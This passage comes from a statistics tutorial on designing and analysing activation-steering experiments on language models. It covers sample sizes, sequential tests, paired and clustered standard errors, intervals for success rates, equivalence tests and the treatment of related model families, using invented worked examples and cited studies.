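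By this formula, the best design is always as many models as possible with one run per arm. But every model also needs a steering vector and a search for its layer and strength. If that preparation takes as much computation as $c$ runs, minimising the standard error for a fixed budget gives

$$n=\frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt c$$

runs per arm. With $\sigma=4$ and $\tau=3$, a preparation cost of 5 runs makes three runs per arm the best choice, and a cost of 20 runs makes it six. Three runs per arm can therefore be a sensible design for an average over models, even though it is a very weak one for any single model.

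Runs of different models also take different amounts of computation. If the computation per run is proportional to the number of parameters, the 70-billion-parameter model uses 55 percent of the total in the six-model example. To estimate the average gain of these six models as precisely as possible, the experimenter should make each model's number of runs inversely proportional to the square root of its computation per run. That gives about 16, 10, 6, 4, 3 and 2 runs per arm from the smallest model to the largest. The total computation stays almost the same, and the standard error from run noise falls from 1.33 to 1.12 points. This division is unsuitable for a claim about model size, because such a claim depends heavily on the largest model's gain.

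The arms of one model don't need equal numbers of runs either. When several arms share one baseline, noise in the baseline affects every comparison. With $k$ such arms and equal standard deviations, the baseline should have about $\sqrt k$ times as many runs as each of them. In an experiment with one steering vector and three control directions, the baseline should therefore have about twice as many runs as any other arm.

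### When to add tasks, samples, runs or models

For a claim about tasks of a certain kind, more tasks are usually worth more than more answers to the same ones. Write $D$ for the variance of the true difference between two models from task to task, $P$ for the prediction variance of each model, $N$ for the number of tasks and $K$ for the number of answers per task from each model. With equal prediction variances, Miller's formula for the smallest difference detectable 80 percent of the time is

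$$\delta=2.80\sqrt{\frac{D+2P/K}{N}}$$

In Miller's example, with 198 questions, $D=1/9$ and $P=1/6$, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6. Asking ten times as many questions, with one answer each, would lower it to about 4.2.

The invented example shows a similar pattern. Increasing the runs per arm from three to 30 on the same 50 tasks lowered the standard error of the smallest model's gain only from 4.8 to 3.7 points. One run per arm on 150 tasks gives a standard error of 3.9 points and requires the same number of answers as the original three runs on 50 tasks.

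More samples make sense when the task set is fixed, either because the claim covers only those tasks or because no more exist. They stop being useful once $2P/K$ is small compared with $D$. A full new run is better than another sample if it can redraw something that all the answers in a run share. In the earlier extended example, the choice of example pairs contributed a standard deviation of 3 points. Suppose the claim covers the method of building vectors, not just one particular vector. If all three steered runs use the same vector, the standard error of the smallest model's gain is 4.4 points on the fixed tasks. Building a new vector for each steered run lowers it to 3.7 points without generating any extra answers.

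*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured these components separately in reinforcement learning. The study trained agents with and without memory, using 30 seeds for each kind, then tested every agent on 64 maps and repeated the test three times. Changing the training seed is like redrawing a steering vector, because it affects all of one agent's scores together.

Detecting a 5-point difference in average success rate would take 43 seeds with one test per agent and 36 with three, so repeating the test helped little. It helped more with a yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task, since 76 percent of the variation in that verdict was testing noise. Three tests per agent cut the seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference in that measure from 93 to 46. A steering paper that reports how many runs passed some threshold would probably have the same problem with testing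 noise.

With 64 fixed maps, 21 seeds were enough for an interval of ±5 points around the difference on those maps, but a claim about new maps required 178 seeds. These numbers apply only to one small task. A pilot that varies each component separately can give the corresponding seed counts for a steering experiment.

A precise result may hold only for the data used to score it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored their agents' programs on flights from 2006, the same year as the data the agents used for tuning. When they applied the programs to flights from 2007, the larger model's advantage fell from 0.0091 to 0.0027, and detecting it would take about 82 runs per arm instead of 21. More runs scored on 2006 flights would not have revealed this drop.

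### Why significant results from small experiments exaggerate

An underpowered experiment often misses a real gain, and when it does find one, it usually overstates it. With three runs per arm and a known standard deviation of 4 points, a measured gain must exceed 6.4 points to be significant. If the true gain is 3 points, every significant positive result is therefore more than twice the true gain, and these results average about 8 points. With 28 runs per arm, they would average 3.4 points.

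In *Beyond Power Calculations*, Gelman and Carlin (2014) call this a Type M (magnitude) error, and they call a significant result with the wrong sign a Type S (sign) error. Type S errors are rare when the true gain is 3 points, but when it is 1 point, about a fifth of the significant results have the wrong sign. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) retells Gelman and Carlin's example of a study with 6 percent power. Its significant results are on average 9.7 times too large, and 24 percent have the wrong sign.

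Testing several models makes it more likely that an exaggerated result will be published. If steering truly adds 3 points to each of six models, the chance that at least one gain is significant is about 62 percent, and a paper that highlights that model will nearly always report a gain of at least 6.4 points. If another lab then plans a replication around an 8-point gain, it will make four runs per arm when it needs 28, and the replication will probably fail even though the steering works.

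Small experiments are common in language research. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) collected claims of improvement on standard benchmarks and estimated that only 46 percent of the comparisons had adequate power. On SST-2, a sentiment test with 1,821 sentences, the smallest reliably detectable improvement was about 1.0 point, while the average claimed improvement was 0.6 points.

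Card and colleagues warn against calculating power from the observed gain. The calculation only restates the p-value. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always comes out at about 50 percent power, whatever the true gain is. Gelman and Carlin recommend design calculations after an experiment, but with an effect size from outside it. For steering, published gains are a risky source because they are subject to the same exaggeration. The smallest gain that would change a decision is a safer choice.

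When no formula fits the planned analysis, Card and colleagues suggest simulation. The experimenter generates thousands of data sets of invented scores with an assumed gain and assumed variances, applies the intended test to each, and counts how often it finds a significant gain. The same results give the average size of the significant gains.

### Adding runs until the result is significant

Suppose the smallest model's gain of 6 points has a p-value of 0.07, and the experimenter decides to make a few more runs. The extra data are useful, but the usual p-value is not valid if the decision to stop depends on it, because each test gives noise another chance to produce a significant result. If steering does nothing, testing after 3 runs per arm and again after 6 gives a false positive 8 percent of the time instead of 5. Testing after 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 runs raises this to 14 percent. As *Always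 Valid Inference* (2015) explains, the rate approaches 100 percent if the experimenter can continue without limit.

The simplest remedy is to treat the first runs as a pilot, use the formula to choose how many new runs to make, and apply the significance test only to the new runs. This discards the pilot's evidence about the gain. Sequential tests let the experimenter stop early without discarding any runs, if they are adopted from the start.

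Group-sequential tests use a stricter significance threshold at each check when an experimenter plans to check the results more than once. With planned checks at 9 and 18 runs per arm, requiring a p-value below 0.029 at each keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent. *AdaStop* (2023) adapts this approach to compare several reinforcement-learning agents with as few runs as possible. It uses permutation tests, which compare the observed result with those obtained by randomly reassigning the scores to the agents, so it doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed.

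Anytime-valid tests let the experimenter check the results at any point, without scheduling the checks in advance. They use an e-value, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if that hypothesis is true. In a fair game, a bettor who starts with 1 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, so the experimenter can reject the null hypothesis as soon as the e-value reaches 20. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) points out that this remains valid even if the experimenter stops because the budget ran out.

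For steering, the bet could be that the true gain is 5 points. If the experimenter makes one baseline run and one steered run at a time and $d$ is the difference between their scores, each pair multiplies the e-value by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{5d-12.5}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is the ratio of the probability density of $d$ under a 5-point gain to its density under no gain. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that multiplying such ratios gives Wald's sequential test without its rule for accepting the null hypothesis. In the smallest model, $d$ is 6 points in each of the three pairs of runs, so with $\sigma=4$ the e-value is $1.73^3$, or about 5.2. That is not enough to reject the null hypothesis, but the experimenter can add more runs. Three more pairs with the same difference would raise the e-value to about 27.

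This freedom reduces power somewhat. With at most ten pairs, the test would detect a true 5-point gain roughly 70 percent of the time, while an ordinary one-sided test after exactly ten pairs would detect it 87 percent of the time. The bet also performs badly if the true gain is much smaller than 5 points, and this version requires a known $\sigma$. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) describes intervals that remain valid at every look without assuming a particular distribution, but they rely on large-sample approximations, so they suit thousands of graded answers better than a dozen run scores.

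Some researchers switch to Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, because they believe stopping rules don't affect them. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, this is true only under specific conditions on the prior and the hypotheses. Even with a valid sequential test, the estimated gain is too large on average when an experiment stops early, because early stopping is usually the result of lucky runs.

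## Testing the gain within one model

When a claim is about a kind of task, the analysis of one model starts from each task's paired difference, described earlier. If the baseline solves a task in one of three runs and the steered model solves it in all three, the paired difference is 67 percentage points. The gain is the mean of these differences, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

### One difference per task

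Miller gives the standard error of a paired comparison over $N$ tasks, where $d_i$ is the difference on task $i$ and $\bar d$ is the gain:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

The analyst doesn't have to estimate the prediction and data variances separately, because the spread of the per-task differences already includes both. In the invented example, the smallest model's gain of 6 points has a paired standard error of 4.8 points over 50 tasks, and the 95% interval runs from −3.7 to +15.7. Treating the arms as two unrelated samples would give a standard error of about 7.9 points and an interval from −9.7 to +21.7, because variation in task difficulty would no longer cancel.

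Wang calculates how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half of them.

| Analysis | Standard error (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

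Averaging removes the noise from sampled answers, and pairing removes most of the noise from the choice of problems. At a score of 50 percent, these two sources of noise are about equally large, so removing only one leaves about half the variance. The last row assumes enough answers to make sampling noise negligible. With three answers per problem, the same figures imply a threshold of roughly 5 to 6 points. A true difference has to be about 1.4 times the threshold for an experiment to detect it 80 percent of the time.

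For answers of a single token, Miller recommends scoring answer probabilities, as Raj did, which leaves no sampling noise to average away.

Averaging also determines what the gain means. In an example from Wang, one model answers each question correctly with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.9. The second scores 30 points higher on average, but both score 100 percent when graded on the most common of many sampled answers. Steering that only makes a model more consistent could therefore produce a large, highly significant gain in average score.

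### Tasks that belong together

The formula above assumes independent tasks. Five questions about one passage, or five rewordings of one question, tend to gain or lose together. Miller's clustered version adds up the deviations within each group $c$ before squaring them, so deviations that share a sign count for more:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

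Miller measured the correction on the scores of single models. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 for 250 mathematics problems, each given in ten languages, but only 1.10 for another reading test. The correction may be smaller for a steering gain, since a hard passage is hard both with and without steering.

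If the 50 invented tasks were five questions on each of ten passages, and the differences within a passage had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would rise from 4.8 to 6.5 points. Ten groups are too few for the clustered formula to be reliable, so it is safer to average the five differences for each passage and compute a t interval from the ten averages. The clustered formula with the usual multiplier of 1.96 would give an interval 18 percent narrower than this t interval.

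Another option is to resample whole groups. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, and resamples the questions rather than the 180 paraphrases.

### Sharing a seed between the arms

An experimenter can sometimes reduce sampling noise by giving both arms the same random draws, an old technique from computer simulation called common random numbers. If scores have the same standard deviation in both arms and a correlation of $\rho$ between matched runs, sharing seeds multiplies the standard error of the gain by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$, so a negative correlation makes it larger.

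Pairing runs by seed can make the confidence interval much narrower. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, simulated an economy with and without a basic income, using the same 22 seeds in both arms. One measure of wealth inequality fell by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with the runs paired by seed, and −0.097 to +0.018 with the same 44 runs treated as independent. Each seed fixed the starting conditions and the whole course of training, and most correlations between the arms were above 0.9.

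In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) describe PyTorch's default sampler as adding random noise to each token's log-probability and picking the token with the highest total. Suppose the baseline gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.40, and steering changes these to 0.65 and 0.35. The two arms then choose different words 5 percent of the time if they share the same noise, and 47 percent of the time if their noise is independent. Benz and colleagues prove that sharing noise reduces the variance for one-token answers when the models are similar enough. In their experiments on three benchmarks, it cut the number of samples needed by up to 75 percent.

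In a long answer, the correlation between the scores can disappear because the shared draws apply to different text once steering changes a token. If steering has a 1 percent chance of changing each token despite the shared noise, the two texts are identical after 100 tokens 37 percent of the time, but almost never after 1,000. Sharing seeds is therefore most useful for short answers and weak steering. The experimenter should also reset the seed for every task so that one longer answer doesn't shift the random numbers for all later tasks.

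Choices that affect the whole run, such as the order of the answer options or the starting state of an agent's environment, are better to share because they still affect the run after the texts diverge.

With three runs per condition, a paired analysis is worthwhile only if the scores of matched runs are strongly correlated. Pairing leaves two degrees of freedom instead of four, which raises the t multiplier from 2.78 to 4.30, so the interval is shorter on average only if the correlation is above roughly 0.5. If the matched runs share nothing, the pairing is arbitrary. For example, the smallest invented model scored 26, 30 and 34 in its baseline runs and 32, 36 and 40 in its steered runs. Pairing them in that order gives three differences of exactly 6 and a standard error of zero. If one list is reversed, the differences are 14, 6 and −2, and the interval is ±20 points.

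### Tests for a handful of run scores

When the claim covers only the tasks in the set, the analyst can compare the run scores directly. The t interval given earlier for the smallest model's gain, −3.1 to +15.1 points, assumes that both arms have the same standard deviation. Welch's test does not assume this. If the steered runs had scored 28, 36 and 44, their standard deviation would be 8 points instead of 4. The gain would still be 6 points, but the Welch interval would be ±16.6 points, compared with ±14.3 from the ordinary test. Welch's test performs almost as well as the ordinary test when the standard deviations are equal, so it is a sensible default, especially when one arm has more runs than the other.

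A permutation test reassigns the scores between the arms and needs more than three runs per arm to reach a p-value of 0.05. With three runs per arm, the six scores can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. For the smallest model, it is 0.20. With four runs per arm, the smallest possible p-value falls to 0.03.

The bootstrap resamples the observed scores with replacement and uses the spread of the resulting gains as the interval. With three runs per arm, this interval is much too narrow. For the smallest model it runs from +0.7 to +11.3 points, which excludes zero, although the t interval from the same six scores extends well below zero.

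Tests over tasks have more observations than tests over runs. The sign-flip test randomly reverses the sign of each task's difference, because if steering has no effect, either arm was equally likely to score higher. The software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which compares evaluation results, tries every pattern of signs for up to 12 tasks and samples patterns at random for larger sets. With one answer per task and arm, the test reduces to counting the tasks on which only one arm succeeded, which is the exact form of McNemar's test, also included in the library.

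Those counts show how much information the task set contains. Suppose steering turns 5 of 50 failures into successes and changes nothing else. A paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.02. But if steering had no effect, five changes in the same direction would be as likely as five coin flips all landing the same way, so the exact two-sided p-value is 0.06. When steering changes few answers, counting the unchanged tasks makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

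An experimenter can test the whole analysis by comparing two independent samples from the same arm. Kaplan did this for 40 versions of the tested models. On one set of questions, the 95% interval for the difference between the two samples excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. A much higher number would have suggested that the intervals were too narrow.

### Intervals for success rates

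The usual interval for a success rate $\hat p$ from $n$ trials is $\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. It relies on the central limit theorem, which states that averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. If an agent succeeds in 10 of 10 runs, this interval has zero width, which suggests certainty that the agent never fails.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every success probability that a normal-approximation test wouldn't reject, using the standard error that probability would imply. With $z=1.96$ it is

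$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 10 successes in 10 runs, this gives 72 to 100 percent. A Bayesian interval that treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand gives almost the same range. After $k$ successes in $n$ runs, the posterior for the true rate is a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$.

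Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared these methods on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true success rates and generated 200 data sets for each rate and size. Nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true rate too rarely at every size, and 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The bootstrap also did poorly, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended percentage. In paired comparisons of two models, every non-Bayesian method they tried fell well short of that percentage with few questions.

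The simulation somewhat favours the Bayesian method because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues tried other distributions and found that the Bayesian method generally still did at least as well as intervals based on the central limit theorem.

Much of the usual interval's failure comes from scores of 0 or 100 percent. If all true rates are equally likely, half of the data sets with three questions contain only successes or only failures, and each of these gives an interval of zero width. With 100 questions, only 2 percent of data sets are like this, but they account for more than a quarter of the intervals that miss the true rate. The usual interval is tolerable for 100 questions and a score near 50 percent, but a poor choice for a model that scores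 97 percent. Wilson and Bayesian intervals take one line of code, so there is little reason to use the usual interval for any number of questions.

Both alternatives still require independent trials, so they suit repeated runs of one task, or one answer to each of many tasks, but not 150 answers to the same 50 tasks.

### Twelve successes against eighteen

Suppose an agent attempts a single task 30 times in each arm and succeeds 12 times without steering and 18 times with it, a gain of 20 percentage points. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.20, which is the probability that randomly dividing the 60 outcomes into two groups of 30 would produce a gap at least this large. Bowyer and colleagues found that this test is conservative with small samples. A normal approximation gives 0.12, but neither value is below 0.05.

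The interval is more informative. Combining the Wilson limits of the two rates gives a gain between −5 and +42 points, and the Bayesian interval is practically the same. The data are therefore compatible with anything from slight harm to a doubling of the success rate. The Bayesian probability that steering helps is about 94 percent, if all rates were equally likely beforehand. If the true rates were 40 and 60 percent, the experiment would have needed about 95 runs per arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain.

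If the 30 attempts were instead 30 different tasks, each tried once per arm, the same totals could support different conclusions. Steering might have fixed 6 tasks that failed without it and broken none, for a p-value of 0.03 in the exact paired test, or it might have fixed 12 and broken 6, for a p-value of 0.24. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a paper reports only "12/30 vs 18/30".

### Gains smaller than the run-to-run standard deviation

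A small gain is best judged against its standard error, which shrinks with more runs and better-matched arms. Authors sometimes instead dismiss such a gain because it lies "within run-to-run variation".

Yadav (2026), in *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?*, trained a very small image classifier with and without pre-training on computer-rendered scenes. Both arms used the same ten divisions of the photographs into training and test sets, with three seeds each. Pre-training lowered accuracy by 0.445 points, about a third of the run-to-run standard deviation of 1.36 points, but the 95% interval for the change, from −0.81 to −0.08, excluded zero.

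Pairing made this possible because divisions that were hard for one arm were also hard for the other. The correlation between the two arms' average scores was 0.993. The paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.35 points, compared with about 1.1 if the arms had been independent.

The result is better supported for the three seeds Yadav used than for new seeds. The differences for the individual seeds were −0.07, −0.84 and −0.43 points, and treating them as the observations gives an interval from −1.4 to +0.5. Yadav acknowledges that none of the three was significant alone. A steering experiment that pairs by task but uses only one or three steering vectors has the same limitation.

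The steering effects in Zolfaghari (2026), *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, were mostly too small for the experiment to detect. Zolfaghari steered seven fine-tuned models along a direction associated with incorrect answers, using 60 prompts per condition. Each error rate had a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, so an unpaired difference between two rates had a standard error of about 9 points. In six of the seven models, the error rate at the strongest positive setting was no more than 5 points above the rate at the strongest negative setting.

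The seventh, a Llama model, showed a difference of 25 points, which sampling noise can't easily explain. But its error rate also rose by about 25 points at moderate strengths in both directions, and most of the steered answers that Zolfaghari inspected were meaningless repetition. The strengths were one and two times the mean activation norm, far above the relative strengths of 0.1 to 0.2 at which other models still wrote fluently. More prompts would have narrowed the intervals, but those answers would still have been meaningless. Zolfaghari rightly draws no conclusion from this evidence about whether the direction has a causal role.

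### Showing that a gain is too small to matter

A non-significant result doesn't show that steering has no effect. The agent with 12 and 18 successes had a p-value of 0.20 and an interval that reached +42 points. To claim that steering has no meaningful effect, the experimenter has to rule out effects large enough to matter.

An equivalence test checks whether the true gain is too small to matter in either direction. Before seeing the results, the experimenter chooses a margin $m$, the smallest gain that would matter. They can claim equivalence only if they reject both the hypothesis that the true gain is at least $+m$ and the hypothesis that it is at most $-m$. With each hypothesis tested at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between $-m$ and $+m$. The weaker claim of "no meaningful gain" only requires the upper end of the interval to be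 below $+m$.

The largest model in the six-model example had a gain of −1 point. With three runs per arm and a known standard deviation of 4 points, its 90% interval is −6.4 to +4.4. An author who had set a margin of 5 points could rule out a meaningful gain on these tasks, but not meaningful harm. With a margin of 3 points, the author could rule out neither. If steering has no effect, an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence within 3 points requires about 31 runs per arm, slightly more than detecting a real 3-point gain.

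A gain can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. With a 3-point margin, a 90% interval of +0.4 to +1.6 points would exclude zero but fall entirely within the margin.

The margin has to be set before the results are known, because someone who has seen the interval can always choose a margin wide enough to contain it. In Yadav's main test, on a larger classifier, the extra stage changed accuracy by +0.31 points, with a 95% interval from −0.85 to +1.47. Before training, Yadav had registered a margin of 1.6 points, based on the gain in an earlier study. The result therefore rules out a benefit of that size, though only by about a tenth of a point.

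Kaplan instead reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval, which lets readers apply their own margin. Kaplan uses ±5 points as a reference but says this margin wasn't fixed before the measurements.

A finding of equivalence also applies only to the conditions tested. Kaplan fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. On questions about self-interest, the model trained on harmful advice gave the aligned answer 1.2 points less often, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +1.4, well inside the 5-point reference. When Kaplan switched off the models' reasoning and asked the same questions, the difference was 30 points.

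## Testing the gain across several models

For a claim about models in general, each model's gain is one paired difference. In the invented six-model example, the differences are +6, +4, +5, +1, +3 and −1 points, with a mean of 3. Pairing is essential because the baselines range from 30 to 88 percent. Comparing the steered and baseline averages as two unrelated samples would give the mean gain a standard error of 12.1 points, compared with 1.1 points using the paired differences.

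### Four tests on the same six gains

The paired t-test divides the average gain by its standard error. The six gains have a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so the standard error is $2.6/\sqrt6=1.06$ and $t=2.82$. With five degrees of freedom, the p-value is 0.037 and the 95% interval is 0.3 to 5.7 points.

The sign-flip test, described earlier for tasks, can also reverse the signs of the models' gains. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) defines the exact p-value as the share of sign patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the observed one:

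$$p=\frac{1}{2^M}\sum_{s}\mathbf{1}\left\{\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}s_m d_m\right|\ge|\bar d|\right\}$$

Here $M$ is the number of models, $d_m$ is the gain of model $m$, and $s$ runs over all patterns of plus and minus signs. Six models have 64 patterns. The observed gains add up to 18, and only three patterns give 18 or more, one with every gain positive and two with a single 1-point gain negative. Their mirror images give −18 or less, so the p-value is 6/64, or 0.094.

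The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces each gain with the rank of its absolute size, which here gives 1.5, 1.5, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The only negative gain has a rank of 1.5. Three of the 64 patterns have negative ranks that add up to 1.5 or less, so the two-sided p-value is also 6/64. The sign test uses only the direction of each gain. Its p-value is the probability that six coin tosses give at least five heads or at least five tails, which is 14/64, or 0.22.

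| Test | What it uses | What it assumes besides independent models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | Sizes of the gains | Normally distributed gains | 0.037 |
| Sign-flip test | Sizes of the gains | Gains symmetric around zero if there is no effect | 0.094 |
| Wilcoxon test | Ranks of the gains | The same symmetry | 0.094 |
| Sign test | Directions only | Positive and negative gains equally likely if there is no effect | 0.22 |

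*Six-model example (invented data).*

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, argues against using the t-test for a closely related problem, comparing two learning algorithms over several data sets. Differences on different data sets may not be comparable in size, one outlier can dominate the average, and a small sample can't show whether the differences are normally distributed. Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon test instead, but *Time for a change* (2016) points out that this test is miscalibrated when the differences aren't symmetric. An intervention that helps most models a little and badly hurts one would produce such asymmetry. Symmetry is guaranteed under the hypothesis that steering has no effect in any model, because the two arms are then interchangeable, but it is an extra assumption if the hypothesis is only that the average gain is zero.

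An author who picks a test after seeing the results could report a p-value of either 0.037 or 0.22 from the same six gains. The t-test will usually be the tempting choice, since the paired t-test found significant differences most often when *Better than Average* (2021) applied several tests to the same pairs of language systems. The author should therefore name the main test before the counted runs. For six models, it is reasonable to use the t-test for its interval and the sign-flip test as a check. In the example, their p-values of 0.037 and 0.094 are some evidence of a positive average gain, but the conclusion depends on assuming that the gains are normally distributed.

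### The smallest p-value a few models can give

A two-sided sign-flip test on $M$ models cannot give a p-value below $2/2^M$, because the observed pattern of signs and its exact reverse both count towards it. This minimum is 0.0625 for five models, 0.031 for six and 0.016 for seven. A test on five models therefore cannot reach 0.05, however large the gains. A test on six can reach it only if all six gains have the same sign, because one gain of the opposite sign raises the p-value to at least 4/64 (0.0625). The Wilcoxon and sign tests have the same limits.

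If steering truly adds 3 points to each of six models, and the run-to-run standard deviation is the usual 4 points, then with three runs per arm all six measured gains are positive about 31 percent of the time. The t-test shows a significant gain 44 percent of the time. With ten runs per arm, all six measured gains would be positive 75 percent of the time.

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a deliberately strict rule for claiming small improvements. A bootstrap interval must lie above zero, and a sign-flip test must give a p-value below 0.05. No result from five or fewer pairs can pass, so an experimenter who adopts the rule needs at least six.

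### Why 36 runs are not 36 observations

In the six-model example, a test that subtracts each model's baseline but counts every run as an independent observation gives a p-value of 0.034. This is close to the t-test's 0.037 only by coincidence, because the run-based test accounts only for the noise between runs. If the six gains had been +14, +8, +6, −2, −3 and −5, the average would still be 3 points and the run-based p-value still 0.034, but the t-test on the six gains would give 0.37.

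Extra runs make false positives more common. Suppose an intervention has no average effect on models in general, but its true effects on individual models have a standard deviation of 3 points. With three runs per arm on six models, the run-based test gives a false positive about 15 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. With 30 runs per arm, the rate rises to 52 percent, because the test estimates the average effect on these six models very precisely, and that estimate is then taken to apply to all models.

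This is pseudoreplication again, a long-standing problem in other sciences. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, found it in 27 percent of 176 experimental studies. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, found it in 12 percent of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36 percent.

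Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) have a similar problem in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They tested whether six models could tell their own words from a user's, and treated each of 200 conversations per model and condition as an independent participant. That is reasonable for a claim about one model. But they also suggest that the pattern across models depends on the number of active parameters (those a model uses for each token), and the sample for that claim is six models, not thousands of conversations. Four of the six are versions of Gemma 3, two with 12 billion parameters and two with 27 billion.

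### Models that are related

Six models from one family amount to fewer than six independent draws, because whatever they share moves all their gains up or down together. This shared shift doesn't appear in the spread of the gains, so the t-test's standard error is too small. *GYROval* quotes a formula from survey sampling for the loss of information, $1+\rho(n-1)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation among $n$ observations. If the true gains of six models had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information about models in general as $6/3.5$, or 1.7, independent models.

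Models from the same family generate similar text. *PhyloLM* (2024) compares the tokens that models generate in the same contexts, much as geneticists compare variants of a gene, and recovers known families and sub-families from these outputs alone. This similarity within families can also create correlations across a panel of models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) related several measures of 21 models' internal representations to the models' transfer scores. One measure had a rank correlation of 0.84 with those scores. Shuffling the scores among all 21 models gave a p-value of 0.0001, but shuffling them only within families gave 0.405, so the measure mostly separated one family from another. A different measure still had a p-value of 0.014 within families.

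The simplest remedy is to average the gains within each family and use one value per family. *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* (Yu, Heyman and colleagues, 2026) provides data for trying this. The researchers inserted extra text into prompts, which isn't steering but raises the same statistical questions. In one condition, a larger model wrote an explanation of a sentence in the prompt. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, accuracy changed as follows.

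| Family | Gains of its models (points) | Family average |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | +4.1 (1 billion), +7.0 (7 billion) | +5.6 |
| Llama | +2.0 (3 billion), −1.4 (8 billion) | +0.3 |
| Gemma | +9.3 (4 billion), +6.9 (27 billion) | +8.1 |
| Qwen | +3.4 (72 billion) | +3.4 |

A t-test on the seven models gives an average gain of 4.5 points, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 7.8 and a p-value of 0.017. On the four family averages, the gain is 4.3 points, but the interval is wider (−0.9 to 9.6) and the p-value rises to 0.08. The evidence that the method works in general is therefore weaker than it appears when each model is counted separately.

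Using one value per family can be too cautious if the members aren't much alike. One can also leave out one family at a time and see how far the average moves. Here the average ranges from 3.0 points without Gemma to 6.1 without Llama, so no single family is responsible for the positive result. *FDE-Bench* (2026) uses a sign-flip test on groups of related tasks, flipping all members of a group together, and this test also suits families of models. Its smallest possible p-value depends on the number of groups. With four families it is 2/16, or 0.125, even when all four averages are positive, as they are in the MedQA data.

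Family names are only a rough guide to how closely models are related. Similarly, *Computational Typology* (2025) notes that a statistical model of languages with one term per family treats Spanish as no closer to Portuguese than to Greek. Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, can also link models with different names. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimated how differently 38 models generate text, and the estimates predicted how correlated their failures were. On 30 of the models, the estimates ranked pairs differently from *PhyloLM*'s measure of lineage. With six models, no method can estimate all these relationships, so a paper should at least list each model's family and any model it is known to have been distilled from. If all six come from one family, the claim should name that family.

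### Models as a chosen set or as a sample

Each measured gain combines an average gain $\mu$, the model's own departure from it $u_m$, and run noise $e_m$:

$$d_m=\mu+u_m+e_m$$

A fixed-effect analysis draws conclusions only about the tested models. Run noise is its only source of uncertainty, so in the six-model example the standard error is 1.33 points and the interval is 0.4 to 5.6. A random-effects analysis treats the models as a sample from a larger population and gives $u_m$ a standard deviation $\tau$, which adds $\tau^2/6$ to the variance of the average. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025) adds another level by grouping results within studies, and an analyst could group models within families the same way.

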